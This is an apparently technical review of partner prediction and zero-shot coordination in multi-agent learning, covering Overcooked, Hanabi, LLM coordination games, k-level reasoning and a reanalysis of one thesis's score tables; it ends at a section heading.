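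The language models often used the light even though their instructions were to play well with other models. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 read the light as a dog. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote that neither code was inherently better before settling on one as the usual choice, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but after being told this, it did so in only about 5%. In the rest, it relied on a shared code that it didn't have. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

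Agents that predict their training partners better could use private signals more often. If Alice learns exactly how her usual Bob responds to the light, she has even less reason to remove the wall. Her estimate of q would be accurate for him but wrong for a stranger, and further training with him would not correct it.

### Situations that never came up in training

An agent may also fail because a new partner leads it into a situation it never encountered in training. Ruhdorfer found a severe case in the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, where the left cook is better placed to deliver soup. The right cook learned only to put onions in the pots, and the left cook learned only to collect a plate and deliver the soup. This works well as long as both do their jobs. But if the left cook doesn't deliver the soup, the right cook never does, and the team scores nothing.

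Ruhdorfer tested this with a scripted partner that only puts onions in pots. With the script in the left position, ordinary self-play agents averaged 0.6 points per game over 100 games, or about three soups in total. When the left-hand script also delivered finished soup, the same agents averaged 258.9. They could work with a scripted partner as long as it did the part of the job they had never learned.

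Partner prediction didn't solve the problem. Self-play agents that predicted the partner's next game event averaged 4.6 points with the onion-only script on the left. Those that also predicted its actions scored 0.0, as did those that predicted its network activations too. An agent that Yu and colleagues had trained with a varied population of partners scored 352.5 with the same script in the same position, so the layout was not the obstacle.

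Gessler and colleagues asked how much of the self-play/cross-play gap in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations like this. They first showed that such situations alone can produce a large gap, using another game in which Bob must guess whether Alice saw a cat or a dog. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, and the game lights one of 2N bulbs. If she presses button a, a cat lights bulb 2a and a dog lights bulb 2a + 1. Bob can always tell which animal Alice saw by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, so they don't need to agree on a code beforehand.

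The self-play agents still did badly with new partners. Each Bob had learned what the bulbs meant only for the buttons its own Alice usually pressed, so it failed when a different Alice pressed others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random saw every bulb and scored perfectly with every Alice.

To test the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents from different seeds on each of five layouts. They then trained another ten in self-play with varied starting positions. Ten times during training, the program had every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started new self-play games from those states. The agents practised from situations that other partners had created, but never trained with those partners. The total amount of training was the same as before.

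| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting states more than doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and nearly eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail in Overcooked mostly because they have seen too few states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The results support the first conclusion, but less fully than the researchers claim. The gap fell only from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring, partly because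 self-play scores also rose, and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Incompatible plans may account for some of the remaining gap.

The saved states also came from the same ten agents that later played each other in the test. This is a reasonable way to find out why those agents failed, but it is weaker evidence that the method would prepare an agent for other kinds of partners.

On the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Gessler and colleagues found no gap between self-play and inter-seed cross-play, even for agents trained with ordinary self-play, but Ruhdorfer's agents got stuck there. Agents from different seeds probably learn the same division of labour, so they seldom meet a partner that doesn't deliver dishes. If so, inter-seed cross-play would miss the weakness, and starting states collected from those agents would do little to fix it.

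Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which seeing more states during training should not be enough to coordinate with a new partner. Each cook sees only its immediate surroundings, and only one of them can see which recipe to make. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, that cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. The Test-Time Protocol layouts have no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and can work out a code as they play. In the Demo Cook layouts, a cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

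The table lists the self-play score, then the cross-play score, for the simpler layout of each type. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for mistakes.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 |
| Test-Time Protocol | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Demo Cook | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |

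Varied starts helped most in Demo Cook, where the partner's ingredients are direct evidence of the recipe. In the other two layouts, average cross-play scores remained below zero. In recordings of the games, self-play agents used private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. New partners did not understand these signals and either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup. Scores varied widely between pairs, so the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

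A prediction loss doesn't provide the missing experience. The stuck cook's partner always delivered the soup during training, so the cook was never trained to predict a partner that leaves the soup in the pot. Even if the cook recognised such a partner, it would still need to know how to fetch a plate and deliver the soup from its own side of the kitchen. To learn that, it needs practice in situations where it has to deliver the soup itself.

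### Reasoning about each other to different depths

An agent can know a game thoroughly and still fail because it misjudges how its partner reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language-model agents that reasoned about their partners to a fixed depth. A depth-0 agent does not try to predict its partner's reasoning. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner has depth 0, predicts the partner's move, and chooses the best response. A depth-2 agent assumes its partner has depth 1.

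In the simplest test, two players repeatedly choose A or B. They earn 5 points when their choices differ and nothing when they match. Each player remembers only the other's last move, and every game starts just after a round in which the choices matched. The maximum score over 15 rounds is 75.

A depth-0 agent sees that its partner also chose A and switches to B. If the partner also has depth 0, it does the same, and their choices match again. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it keeps its own choice. Two depth-1 agents therefore both stay on A, because each expects the other to switch. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a depth-0 agent does.

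The scores fit this reasoning. Pairs whose depths differed by one scored 75, and all other pairs scored 0. The same mismatch caused trouble in more complicated games. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs whose depths differed by one took 44 to 51 steps on average to finish the task, while other pairs took 84 to 100. Mu and colleagues counted a failure to finish as 100 steps.

Depth mattered less in a game with three choices, where two of the three moves would work with any given partner. Two depth-1 agents averaged 54 points, while a depth-1 agent with a depth-2 partner averaged 47. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's answers more random here, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the extra option. Either way, the problem appears to be most serious when only one response works and both agents reason predictably.

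More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Hayler and colleagues gave models more room to reason in their game with the light and the wall, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often. But Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated less well, because their reasoning more often led them to assume that they shared a code with their partner.

Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi before turning to other-play, and they report the results in an appendix. They trained a level-1 agent to play well with a player that moved at random, then a level-2 agent to play well with the level-1 agent, and so on. A random player's hints have no hidden meaning, so the level-1 agent should learn to rely on grounded information, and later levels might build on that in a way that other training runs would reproduce.

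The agents played poorly. From level 5 to level 10, odd levels scored between 6 and 7 points in cross-play and even levels scored about 2. The best self-play score at any level was 10.3, while ordinary training reached 23 in less than 20 hours. Hu and colleagues also tried a cognitive hierarchy, in which each agent trains with all the levels below it. Its fifth level scored 7.2 in self-play and 2.0 in cross-play after several days of training.

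These tests always paired agents from the same level, although each k-level agent had trained to play with the level below. This mismatch may have lowered even the self-play scores. Hu and colleagues point to a different problem, that neither approach could solve the lever game. With a partner that pulls levers at random, each 1.0 lever has an expected payoff of 0.10 and the 0.9 lever 0.09. Level 1 therefore picks one of the nine 1.0 levers arbitrarily, and every later level copies it. An agent from another run still has only a one-in-nine chance of matching.

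*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later made the approach work by training all the levels at the same time. Training them one after another gives each level a fixed partner whose quirks it can adapt to, which leads to arbitrary codes. With simultaneous training, the level below keeps changing, so its quirks don't last long enough to rely on. Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent to play well with the whole hierarchy, and report that it achieved competitive cross-play scores in Hanabi without knowing the game's symmetries. The earlier failure therefore had more to do with the training procedure than with the idea of levels, though simultaneous training would not solve the lever game, where level 1 still has nine equally good choices.

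Prediction can help with mismatched depth if the agent predicts its current partner. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that considers three possible partners, with depths 0, 1 and 2. It tracks which one has best predicted the real partner's moves and responds accordingly. In the two-choice game, it scored 70 or 75 with every fixed-depth partner. Learning to predict a single training partner would not give an agent this ability, because a new partner may have a different depth.

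Even the adaptive agent scored 0 when paired with a copy of itself, probably because both agents kept revising their predictions in the same way at the same time. A second version chose among the three predictions at random but favoured those that had been most accurate. Two copies of that version averaged 68 points.

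## What a prediction loss learns from a single training partner

When an agent trains with one partner, every example for its prediction task comes from that partner. The agent can become very good at predicting its partner without learning anything that holds for other players. This matters more when a new partner behaves very differently from the training partner, and when the correct prediction depends on the partner's habits rather than on the rules of the game.

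### What the best predictor learns

Let h be everything the agent has observed so far in a game, and let y be the correct answer to the prediction task, such as the partner's next action. The network gives that answer a probability q(y | h). Training with a partner π2 minimises the average of −ln q(y | h) over their games. For any one history, that average has two parts:

average loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q), where P = P(y | h, π2)

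P is how often each answer turns out to be correct at this point in games with π2. H(P), the entropy, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the partner doesn't always do the same thing. KL(P ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q when the answers really follow P:

KL(P ‖ q) = Σ P(y) ln [ P(y) / q(y) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Better predictions can reduce only the divergence, so the loss is lowest when q(y | h) = P(y | h, π2).

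A new partner, π2′, gives answers that follow a different distribution, P′. If the network has learned the training partner's distribution P exactly, its extra loss with the new partner is KL(P′ ‖ P). More training with the old partner cannot reduce this loss, because it only brings q closer to P.

A made-up example shows how large the penalty can be. At one point in a game, the training partner heads for the tomatoes 95% of the time and otherwise for the onions, while a stranger heads for the tomatoes only 20% of the time. A network that has learned the 95% figure has an extra loss of 1.91 with the stranger, about ten times the 0.19 it would have from an uninformed guess of 50% for each option.

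That comparison applies to histories that came up in training. The training loss does not constrain q in the unfamiliar situations that a new partner can create, though the prediction may still be good if the situation resembles familiar ones.

In real training, unlike in the derivation, the network never reaches the exact minimum and the partner is usually learning too. The agent therefore plays with successive versions of the partner. These add some variety, but they all come from one training run, and the latest batches of games pull the predictions towards the partner's current habits.

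The derivation is also about prediction accuracy, and an agent can predict its partner badly without losing points. Ruhdorfer suggests that accuracy and score are linked because prediction tasks bias the agent towards its training partner, which raises its score with that partner and lowers it with others. This would fit the Overcooked scores, but the derivation alone does not prove it. An ordinary self-play agent also learns only from games with one partner, so prediction would worsen coordination with new partners only if it made the agent rely more on its training partner's habits when choosing actions.

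### Why the target matters

The penalty KL(P′ ‖ P) depends on how much the correct prediction varies from partner to partner. If the target is the partner's next action, P is the partner's policy, averaged over anything the partner can see but the agent cannot. The rules determine which actions are legal, and the partner's policy determines how likely each legal action is.

Game events probably vary somewhat less. A cook holding soup can do little except deliver it or put it down, so most competent partners will do the same thing next, even if they take different routes. Activations should vary most, since two networks can behave identically while storing the same information differently.

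A hidden fact about the game is different because part of the evidence for it comes from the rules. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, write out how a player should update its beliefs after a partner's action a and a new observation o. In simplified form:

new belief(s) ∝ old belief(s) × π2(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

Here s is one possible version of the game so far, including the hidden cards. The last factor depends only on the rules. For example, a hint that points out all the red cards in a hand rules out every version in which one of the other cards is red. The middle factor is the partner's policy, which plays the same role as in Yuan and colleagues' cooking game. Conventions enter the calculation through this factor.

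Muglich and colleagues call a belief grounded if it leaves out the middle factor and relies on the rules alone. Sometimes the rules are enough to settle the question. On the first turn of a Hanabi game, every 1 is playable, so a card identified by a hint as a 1 can be played, whoever gives the hint. P and P′ are then identical and the extra loss is zero. At other times the rules determine little, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the partner's convention.

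The formula breaks down for a signal that the training partner never uses. If π2(a | s) is zero for every s, all the new beliefs come out as zero and cannot be normalized into probabilities. Even an agent that knew its training partner's policy exactly could not use the formula to interpret that signal.

### One hint, three partners

The following numbers are an invented illustration. A player holds a card that is playable with probability 0.30, judging by the rules and the visible cards. Its training partner gives a certain hint with probability 0.90 if the card is playable and 0.05 if it is not. After that hint, the probability that the card is playable is

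(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 = 0.885

A network trained to predict whether its own cards are playable will learn this value. A correct play earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and not playing earns nothing, so playing a card that is playable with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average. The agent learns to play the card after the hint.

Then the agent meets two strangers. The first gives the hint equally often whether or not the card is playable, so the hint carries no information and the true probability stays at 0.30. The second has the reverse convention and gives the hint with probability 0.05 if the card is playable and 0.90 if it is not, so the true probability is 0.015 / 0.645, or 0.023. The agent predicts 0.885 in every case.

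| Partner | True probability after the hint | Extra prediction loss | Average points from playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 0.885 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Stranger with uninformative hints | 0.30 | 0.94 | −0.40 |
| Stranger with the reverse convention | 0.023 | 2.01 | −0.95 |

The last column understates the loss from the reverse convention, because the second stranger gives the hint more than twice as often as the training partner. Averaged over all cards, hinted or not, the agent gains 0.235 points per card with its training partner and loses 0.615 with the second stranger.

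An agent that used only the grounded belief would keep its estimate at 0.30 and never play the card. It would earn nothing with any of the three partners, which is better than losing with the strangers but worse than gaining with the training partner. Self-play therefore favours the convention, with or without a prediction loss. Hidden-state prediction can transfer better than action prediction, but only to the extent that the evidence comes from the rules or from conventions that strangers happen to share.

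### What several partners would change

With several training partners, the best prediction changes. If k stands for the partner, the loss is lowest when

q(y | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) P(y | h, k)

When a network trains with several partners, it can reduce its loss by inferring from the history h which partner k it is probably playing with. With only one training partner, P(k | h) is always 1, so evidence about the partner's identity can't reduce the loss.

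If half the training partners in the card example follow the original convention and half follow the reverse, the agent learns to identify a partner's convention before relying on it. An unknown partner's first hint leaves the probability that the card is playable at 0.30, so the agent does not play it. If that card later turns out to have been playable, the odds are 18 to 1 that the partner follows the original convention. When the partner next hints about a different card with the same starting probability, the probability that it is playable rises to 0.79, and playing it is worth 0.59 points on average.

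Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, found both effects with ToMnet, a network that watches other agents in small grid worlds and predicts their actions. ToMnet does not play, so the results concern only prediction. In the simplest experiment, each agent had a fixed probability of making each of five moves. In some populations each agent nearly always repeated one move, while in others the agents moved more randomly. The researchers trained a separate observer for each population, using 1,000 of its agents.

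The right prediction depends heavily on which population the agent comes from. If an agent moves left once, the probability that it will move left again is 0.96 under Bayes' rule if it comes from the most predictable population, but only 0.25 if it comes from the most random one. The observers learned to approximate the right inference for the population they had trained on. They applied the same assumptions to agents from other populations, and Rabinowitz and colleagues measured the resulting error as the KL divergence between the agents' true and predicted policies. An observer trained on a mixture of populations learned to infer what kind of agent it was watching and adjust its predictions.

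Muglich and colleagues tested something similar in Hanabi, using 13 agents trained with a self-play method called the simplified action decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play, so they relied on very different conventions. The researchers then trained separate networks on recorded games by one, six or twelve of the agents to predict a player's hidden cards, and tested each network on an agent it had not seen.

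The networks trained on several agents predicted the new agent's cards almost as accurately as a network trained on that agent itself. This comparison accounts for the uncertainty that no predictor could avoid. Accuracy with a new agent also tended to depend on whether that agent could cooperate with one of the training agents. For agents trained with the simplified action decoder, this pattern was clearer when the network predicted whether a card was playable or safe to discard than when it predicted the exact card. Muglich and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents' conventions are mostly about what to do with a card.

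Both experiments support the derivation and show what a predictor learns from its data. Neither used an auxiliary loss in an agent that was learning to play, so they don't show how an agent would use what the predictor learns.

### The case for reusable features

Learning to predict one partner may still help an agent coordinate with new partners, even if its predictions about them are wrong. To predict a cook's next move, a network has to represent where the cook is, what it is carrying, how full the pots are and which routes are clear. An agent needs the same information whoever its partner is. Game rewards can be a poor way to learn it because they often arrive long after the events that produced them. Muglich and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning alone is often too weak a signal to teach a network a good summary of its history.

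On this view, the final layer may learn that this partner goes to the tomatoes, while the layers below learn to represent the partner's position and direction, which are also informative about other partners.

Hedayatian and colleagues' results suggested that an agent with memory may model its partner without any prediction loss. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly in a version of Overcooked where partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent received only the game reward, but it could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it benefited from knowing the partner's strengths.

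The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a partner's speed from the numbers in the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game and became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could choose their jobs, lower for agents trained with one partner, and much lower for agents that had trained with varied partners but could not choose their jobs.

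The agents trained with varied partners also scored higher with new partners than agents trained with a single partner. The new partners were partly familiar, since two of the five speeds used in testing had also appeared in training. Still, the results suggest that variety and an incentive to take the partner into account matter more than an explicit prediction task.

The single-partner agents offer some support to both sides. Their memories carried information about partners they had never met, which fits the reusable-features view. But to extract it, the researchers had to train probes on labelled examples from many partners, and the probes' success doesn't show that the agents themselves used the information.

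### Can an agent's network tell partners apart?

Ruhdorfer ran a related test on agents with and without partner prediction. Each agent played 100 games with each of ten partners, eight trained and two scripted. For each game, Ruhdorfer averaged the output of the agent's recurrent layer over all time steps and reduced the result to two numbers. Ruhdorfer then trained a classifier on 70% of the games to identify the partner and tested it on the rest.

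On average, the classifier identified the exact partner just under 38% of the time for agents with prediction tasks and just under 35% for those without, against 10% for random guessing. In an easier version, it only had to sort partners into three groups, scripted partners and those produced by each of two training methods. Accuracy was then 67.9% with prediction tasks and 54.4% without, against 36% for random guessing.

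Accuracy on the exact partner varied widely among the predicting agents, from 12.2% to 70.3%, and both extremes came from the same kitchen, Many Orders. One agent without prediction tasks reached 57.0% there, more than all but one of the predicting agents. Recognising partners was not clearly connected with playing well. For the agent with the best mean cross-play score in Asymmetric Advantages, the classifier identified the exact partner only 14.0% of the time and its type 50.0% of the time.

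High classifier accuracy would not prove that an agent represents its partner. The recurrent layer also encodes the state of the kitchen, which varies with the partner. If a scripted cook never delivers soup, for instance, finished soup stays in the pots longer, and the classifier could recognise that cook from the pots alone. Low accuracy would not show that the agent ignores its partner either, because reducing the layer to two numbers discards most of its information.

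All the agents in the embedding test had trained with varied populations. Ruhdorfer did not run the test on the self-play agents, whose cross-play scores fell when they predicted their partner. The thesis also does not report how accurately any agent predicted its partner's actions, events or activations, with familiar partners or new ones. The test therefore gives weak support to the idea that prediction tasks make partners easier to tell apart, and it cannot show what an agent learns from a single partner.

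### Language models that predict each other's reasoning

The newer method in *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far for the reusable-features view. It trains a language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the reasoning of a partner that is another copy of the same model. In each training example, the partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next, and the method records the model's internal activations at ten points in that text. The agent, which sees only its own side of the game, has to produce ten vectors that match those activations.

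The loss for each example is one minus the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Training uses no game reward. When the agent later plays, it first produces its ten predictions, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

In Overcooked, the agent trained with ToM2Vec averaged 106.7 points over three kitchens, compared with 94.7 for the untrained model. When given its partner's actual intention and next action, the untrained model scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain available from that information. A version that learned to describe the partner's reasoning in words averaged 97.6.

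The partner in these games was Qwen3-8B, as in training. It was also the partner for the main results in the other games, including Hanabi, where the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3. Only the Overcooked tests also included partners from other model families, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4. The table gives average scores over the three kitchens.

| Partner | Untrained agent | ToM2Vec agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
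| Qwen3-8B (training partner) | 95.7 | 106.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 167.3 | 184.7 | 10% |
| Gemma-4 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 10% |

The agent's proportional gains were about as large with new partners as with its training partner, Qwen3-8B, and it improved in every kitchen. If it had learned only Qwen3-8B's peculiarities, it should have gained less with the other models. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that it learned a general model of how partners reason.

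But several features of the experiment make it an easier case than ordinary self-play. ToM2Vec's agents never trained for reward, so they had no incentive to develop private conventions together. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, and may share a common-sense idea of how to run a kitchen. P and P′ in the derivation may therefore have been close from the start. The Overcooked training examples also came from games with a random player, which probably exposed the agent to a wider range of situations than games between two settled partners would.

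The higher scores could also come from general improvement at the game. To check whether the agent understood its partner better, Sivakumaran and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions with six possible answers. The trained agent identified the partner's next action 64.0% of the time, up from 55.3%, the partner's current subtask 62.3% of the time, up from 53.0%, and what the partner believed the agent was doing 52.3% of the time, up from 41.7%. The paper does not report these results separately for GPT-5.4 or Gemma-4, so it doesn't show that the agent predicts new partners better, only that it scores higher with them.

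Another test checked whether the agent revised its predictions during play. The partner started midway between the onions and the dishes and walked towards one of them. As it approached the dishes, the trained model assigned more probability to reasoning about dishes and less to reasoning about onions. The opposite happened when the partner walked towards the onions. This kind of inference should transfer to new partners, because a cook's direction of travel is good evidence of its destination whatever its conventions are.

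### What each view predicts for strangers

Under both views, an agent should predict its training partner better than it predicts a stranger. The views differ on how much of its advantage over an agent trained without the prediction task should remain with strangers. If prediction mainly teaches the partner's habits, the advantage should shrink or disappear, and the agent could do worse than a simple guess, as in the tomato example. Its error should also grow with the difference between the partners' policies, and should be larger for actions than for facts largely determined by the rules. If prediction mainly teaches reusable features, some of the advantage should remain, and training longer with the same partner should not erode it.

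One experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train self-play agents with and without a prediction loss, then measure the predicting agent's accuracy with new partners. Next, they would freeze both agents, give each a new prediction layer, train that layer on a few games with the same partners, and test it on other games. If the predicting agent's original predictions were poor but its new layer learned faster than the other agent's, the original predictions were specific to its training partner, while its underlying features were reusable.

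## Partner prediction in Overcooked self-play

Ruhdorfer trained four kinds of self-play agent on each of two Overcooked layouts, Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders. The ordinary agent had no prediction task. The event agent predicted its partner's next game event, the event-action agent also predicted the partner's next action, and the all-three agent predicted the partner's network activations as well. The agents then played with their training partners and with each other. Each score is an average over 100 games.

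| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages: self-play | Asymmetric Advantages: mean cross-play | Many Orders: self-play | Many Orders: mean cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 187.7 | 204.4 | 105.5 | 86.7 |
| Event | 192.9 | 174.4 | 109.6 | 48.3 |
| Event-action | 224.3 | 157.7 | 115.8 | 58.7 |
| All-three | 308.3 | 177.3 | 129.6 | 75.2 |

Each added task raised the self-play score on both layouts. The largest difference was on Asymmetric Advantages, where the agent trained with all three tasks scored 120.6 points more than the ordinary agent, or about six more soups per game. But the ordinary agent had the highest mean cross-play score on both layouts. Ruhdorfer concludes that the prediction tasks made the agents better at the game but too specialised in playing with themselves.

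However, cross-play scores did not fall steadily as the number of tasks grew. The event-action agent did worst on Asymmetric Advantages and the event agent did worst on Many Orders, while the all-three agent did best of the predicting agents on both. These scores are also averages, and results varied widely between partners.

### Partners and seats in Asymmetric Advantages

The table below gives the score for every pairing on Asymmetric Advantages. Scores mirrored across the diagonal appear to come from the same two agents with their seats swapped.

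| | Ordinary | Event | Event-action | All-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 187.7 | 164.6 | 215.7 | 165.7 |
| **Event** | 159.8 | 192.9 | 107.8 | 280.9 |
| **Event-action** | 214.8 | 215.1 | 224.3 | 85.2 |
| **All-three** | 305.9 | 118.4 | 107.8 | 308.3 |

The all-three agent scored 305.9 with the ordinary agent, almost as much as with its own training partner, but the pair scored only 165.7 after swapping seats. Seats matter on this layout because self-play teams tend to have the left cook make deliveries and the right cook handle onions, as the teams in *ROTATE* (2025) also did.

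Ruhdorfer's tests with scripted partners suggest why the two scores differ so much. With a scripted partner on the right that only loaded onions, the all-three agent scored 327.1 from the left seat and the ordinary agent 169.0. The thesis does not specify which seat the table's rows stand for, but if it is the left, both cross-play scores are close to what the same left cook earned with the script. The all-three agent had apparently become much better at delivering soup, and the ordinary agent could keep it supplied with onions. If so, what the all-three agent learned in self-play also helped with a new partner, as long as that partner took the usual role.

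This explanation does not fit every pairing. The event agent, playing on the left, scored 173.7 with the same script but 280.9 with the all-three agent. When the all-three agent played on the left, it scored only 118.4 and 107.8 with the other two predicting agents. Some left and right cooks worked together far better than others, for reasons that are not clear from the scores.

The ordinary agent's higher average came almost entirely from the column position, where it averaged 226.8, against 166.0 for the event agent, 143.8 for the event-action agent and 177.3 for the all-three agent. In the row position, the four agents had similar mean cross-play scores, from 171.7 to 182.8. Without its score of 305.9 with the all-three agent, the ordinary agent would still have averaged 187.3 in the column position. That score is also not why the ordinary agent's overall average was higher than the all-three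 agent's, because it counts equally towards both.

Each agent's average leaves out the agent itself, so the averages cover slightly different sets of partners. Comparing two agents only on the two partners they share is fairer, and it increases the ordinary agent's lead to 45 points over the event agent, 70 over the event-action agent and 41 over the all-three agent.

### A discrepancy in the Many Orders scores

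On Asymmetric Advantages, the mean cross-play scores in the thesis match the scores for individual pairings. On Many Orders, they don't. Ruhdorfer gives these scores for the pairings:

| | Ordinary | Event | Event-action | All-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 105.5 | 104.1 | 13.4 | 32.6 |
| **Event** | 100.0 | 109.6 | 14.2 | 31.1 |
| **Event-action** | 4.9 | 115.8 | 115.8 | 112.5 |
| **All-three** | 150.9 | 35.8 | 88.2 | 129.6 |

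Averaging each agent's row and column, excluding the diagonal, gives 67.7 for the ordinary agent, 66.8 for the event agent, 58.2 for the event-action agent and 75.2 for the all-three agent. The thesis reports 86.7, 48.3, 58.7 and 75.2, respectively.

The problem appears to be in the event-action row. Swapping its first two scores, 4.9 and 115.8, changes the averages to 86.1, 48.4, 58.2 and 75.2, close to the reported figures. The remaining differences disappear if the 115.8 was originally about 119.1. Working backward from the reported average for either the ordinary agent or the event-action agent gives that number. The 115.8 may be a copying error, since it is also the event-action agent's self-play score.

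The reported averages are therefore probably right, and the row should probably read 119.1, 4.9, 115.8 and 112.5. Only the original game records could confirm this. If the printed individual scores are correct instead, the all-three agent had the best mean cross-play score on Many Orders, and the event agent did about as well as the ordinary agent. The claim that all the predicting agents did worse in cross-play would then hold only on Asymmetric Advantages. The two doubtful cells do not affect the self-play scores or the all-three agent's average of 75.2.

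Seating made a large difference on this layout too, even though both cooks share the same kitchen. The all-three agent scored 150.9 with the ordinary agent in one seating and 32.6 in the other. The higher score was more than any agent scored in self-play.

### Why a wider gap can be misleading

Ruhdorfer also compares the agents by the gap between their self-play and cross-play performance, which widened for every predicting agent. The table shows how each predicting agent differed from the ordinary agent, using the averages reported in the thesis.

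| Layout | Agent | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Event | +5.2 | −30.0 | +35.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Event-action | +36.6 | −46.7 | +83.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | All-three | +120.6 | −27.1 | +147.7 |
| Many Orders | Event | +4.1 | −38.4 | +42.5 |
| Many Orders | Event-action | +10.3 | −28.0 | +38.3 |
| Many Orders | All-three | +24.1 | −11.5 | +35.6 |

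The all-three agent had by far the widest gap on Asymmetric Advantages, but more than four-fifths of the increase came from its higher self-play score. Even with the ordinary agent's mean cross-play score of 204.4, its gap would have been about 104 points. The event agent's gap widened much less, but its mean cross-play score fell slightly further. On these figures, the all-three agent is a better choice than the event agent for working with new partners, despite its wider gap.

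If the Many Orders pairings are correct as printed, the all-three agent scored higher than the ordinary agent in both self-play and cross-play, yet had a larger gap between the two scores (54 points against 38). Researchers therefore have to compare cross-play scores to find out whether prediction harmed an agent's play with others.

### Scripted partners

Ruhdorfer next tested the agents with simple scripts that Yu and colleagues had written. On each layout, one script only put ingredients in pots and the other also delivered finished soup. The scripts used onions on Asymmetric Advantages and tomatoes on Many Orders. The Many Orders figures below are averages over the two seats.

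| Partner | Ordinary | Event | Event-action | All-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions only, script on left | 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Onions only, script on right | 169.0 | 173.7 | 99.5 | 327.1 |
| Onions and delivery, script on left | 258.9 | 215.9 | 231.8 | 293.5 |
| Onions and delivery, script on right | 178.5 | 177.9 | 175.6 | 178.9 |
| Tomatoes only | 77.7 | 37.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Tomatoes and delivery | 202.9 | 198.4 | 176.1 | 185.8 |
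| Average over all eight tests | 146.0 | 130.4 | 109.8 | 149.7 |

The all-three agent had the highest average only because of its results on Asymmetric Advantages, where it averaged 199.9, compared with 151.8 for the ordinary agent. On Many Orders, it averaged 99.6, below the ordinary agent's 140.3. The score of 327.1 accounts for most of the difference on Asymmetric Advantages, but the all-three agent also did better with the delivering script on the left. It was a stronger cook on that layout, but scored nothing when the left-hand partner didn't deliver.

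On Many Orders, the predicting agents did much worse with the tomato-only script, probably because they seldom delivered soup. Their scores rose sharply when the script made the deliveries. They may also have ruined some of the script's soups by adding onions. Yu and colleagues saw this on another layout, Distant Tomato, where an agent trained only with onion-cooking partners kept adding onions to a tomato cook's pots. But adding onions would also have lowered the agents' scores with the script that delivered, since it used tomatoes too.

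Other researchers have found similar failures in agents without partner prediction. In *Role Play* (2024), two methods that train an agent with many partners did well on Asymmetric Advantages with a scripted partner that delivered soup, but struggled with one that loaded onions. The paper attributes this to the agents' training partners, which rarely loaded pots.

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent with self-play partners from several seeds. With four scripted partners it had not trained with, the agent loaded no onions but did 56% of the soup scooping, and its lowest score with any of them was zero. The tomato results raise the possibility that prediction makes agents more likely to get stuck in one role, at least on Many Orders.

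### Robustness tests and a simulated human

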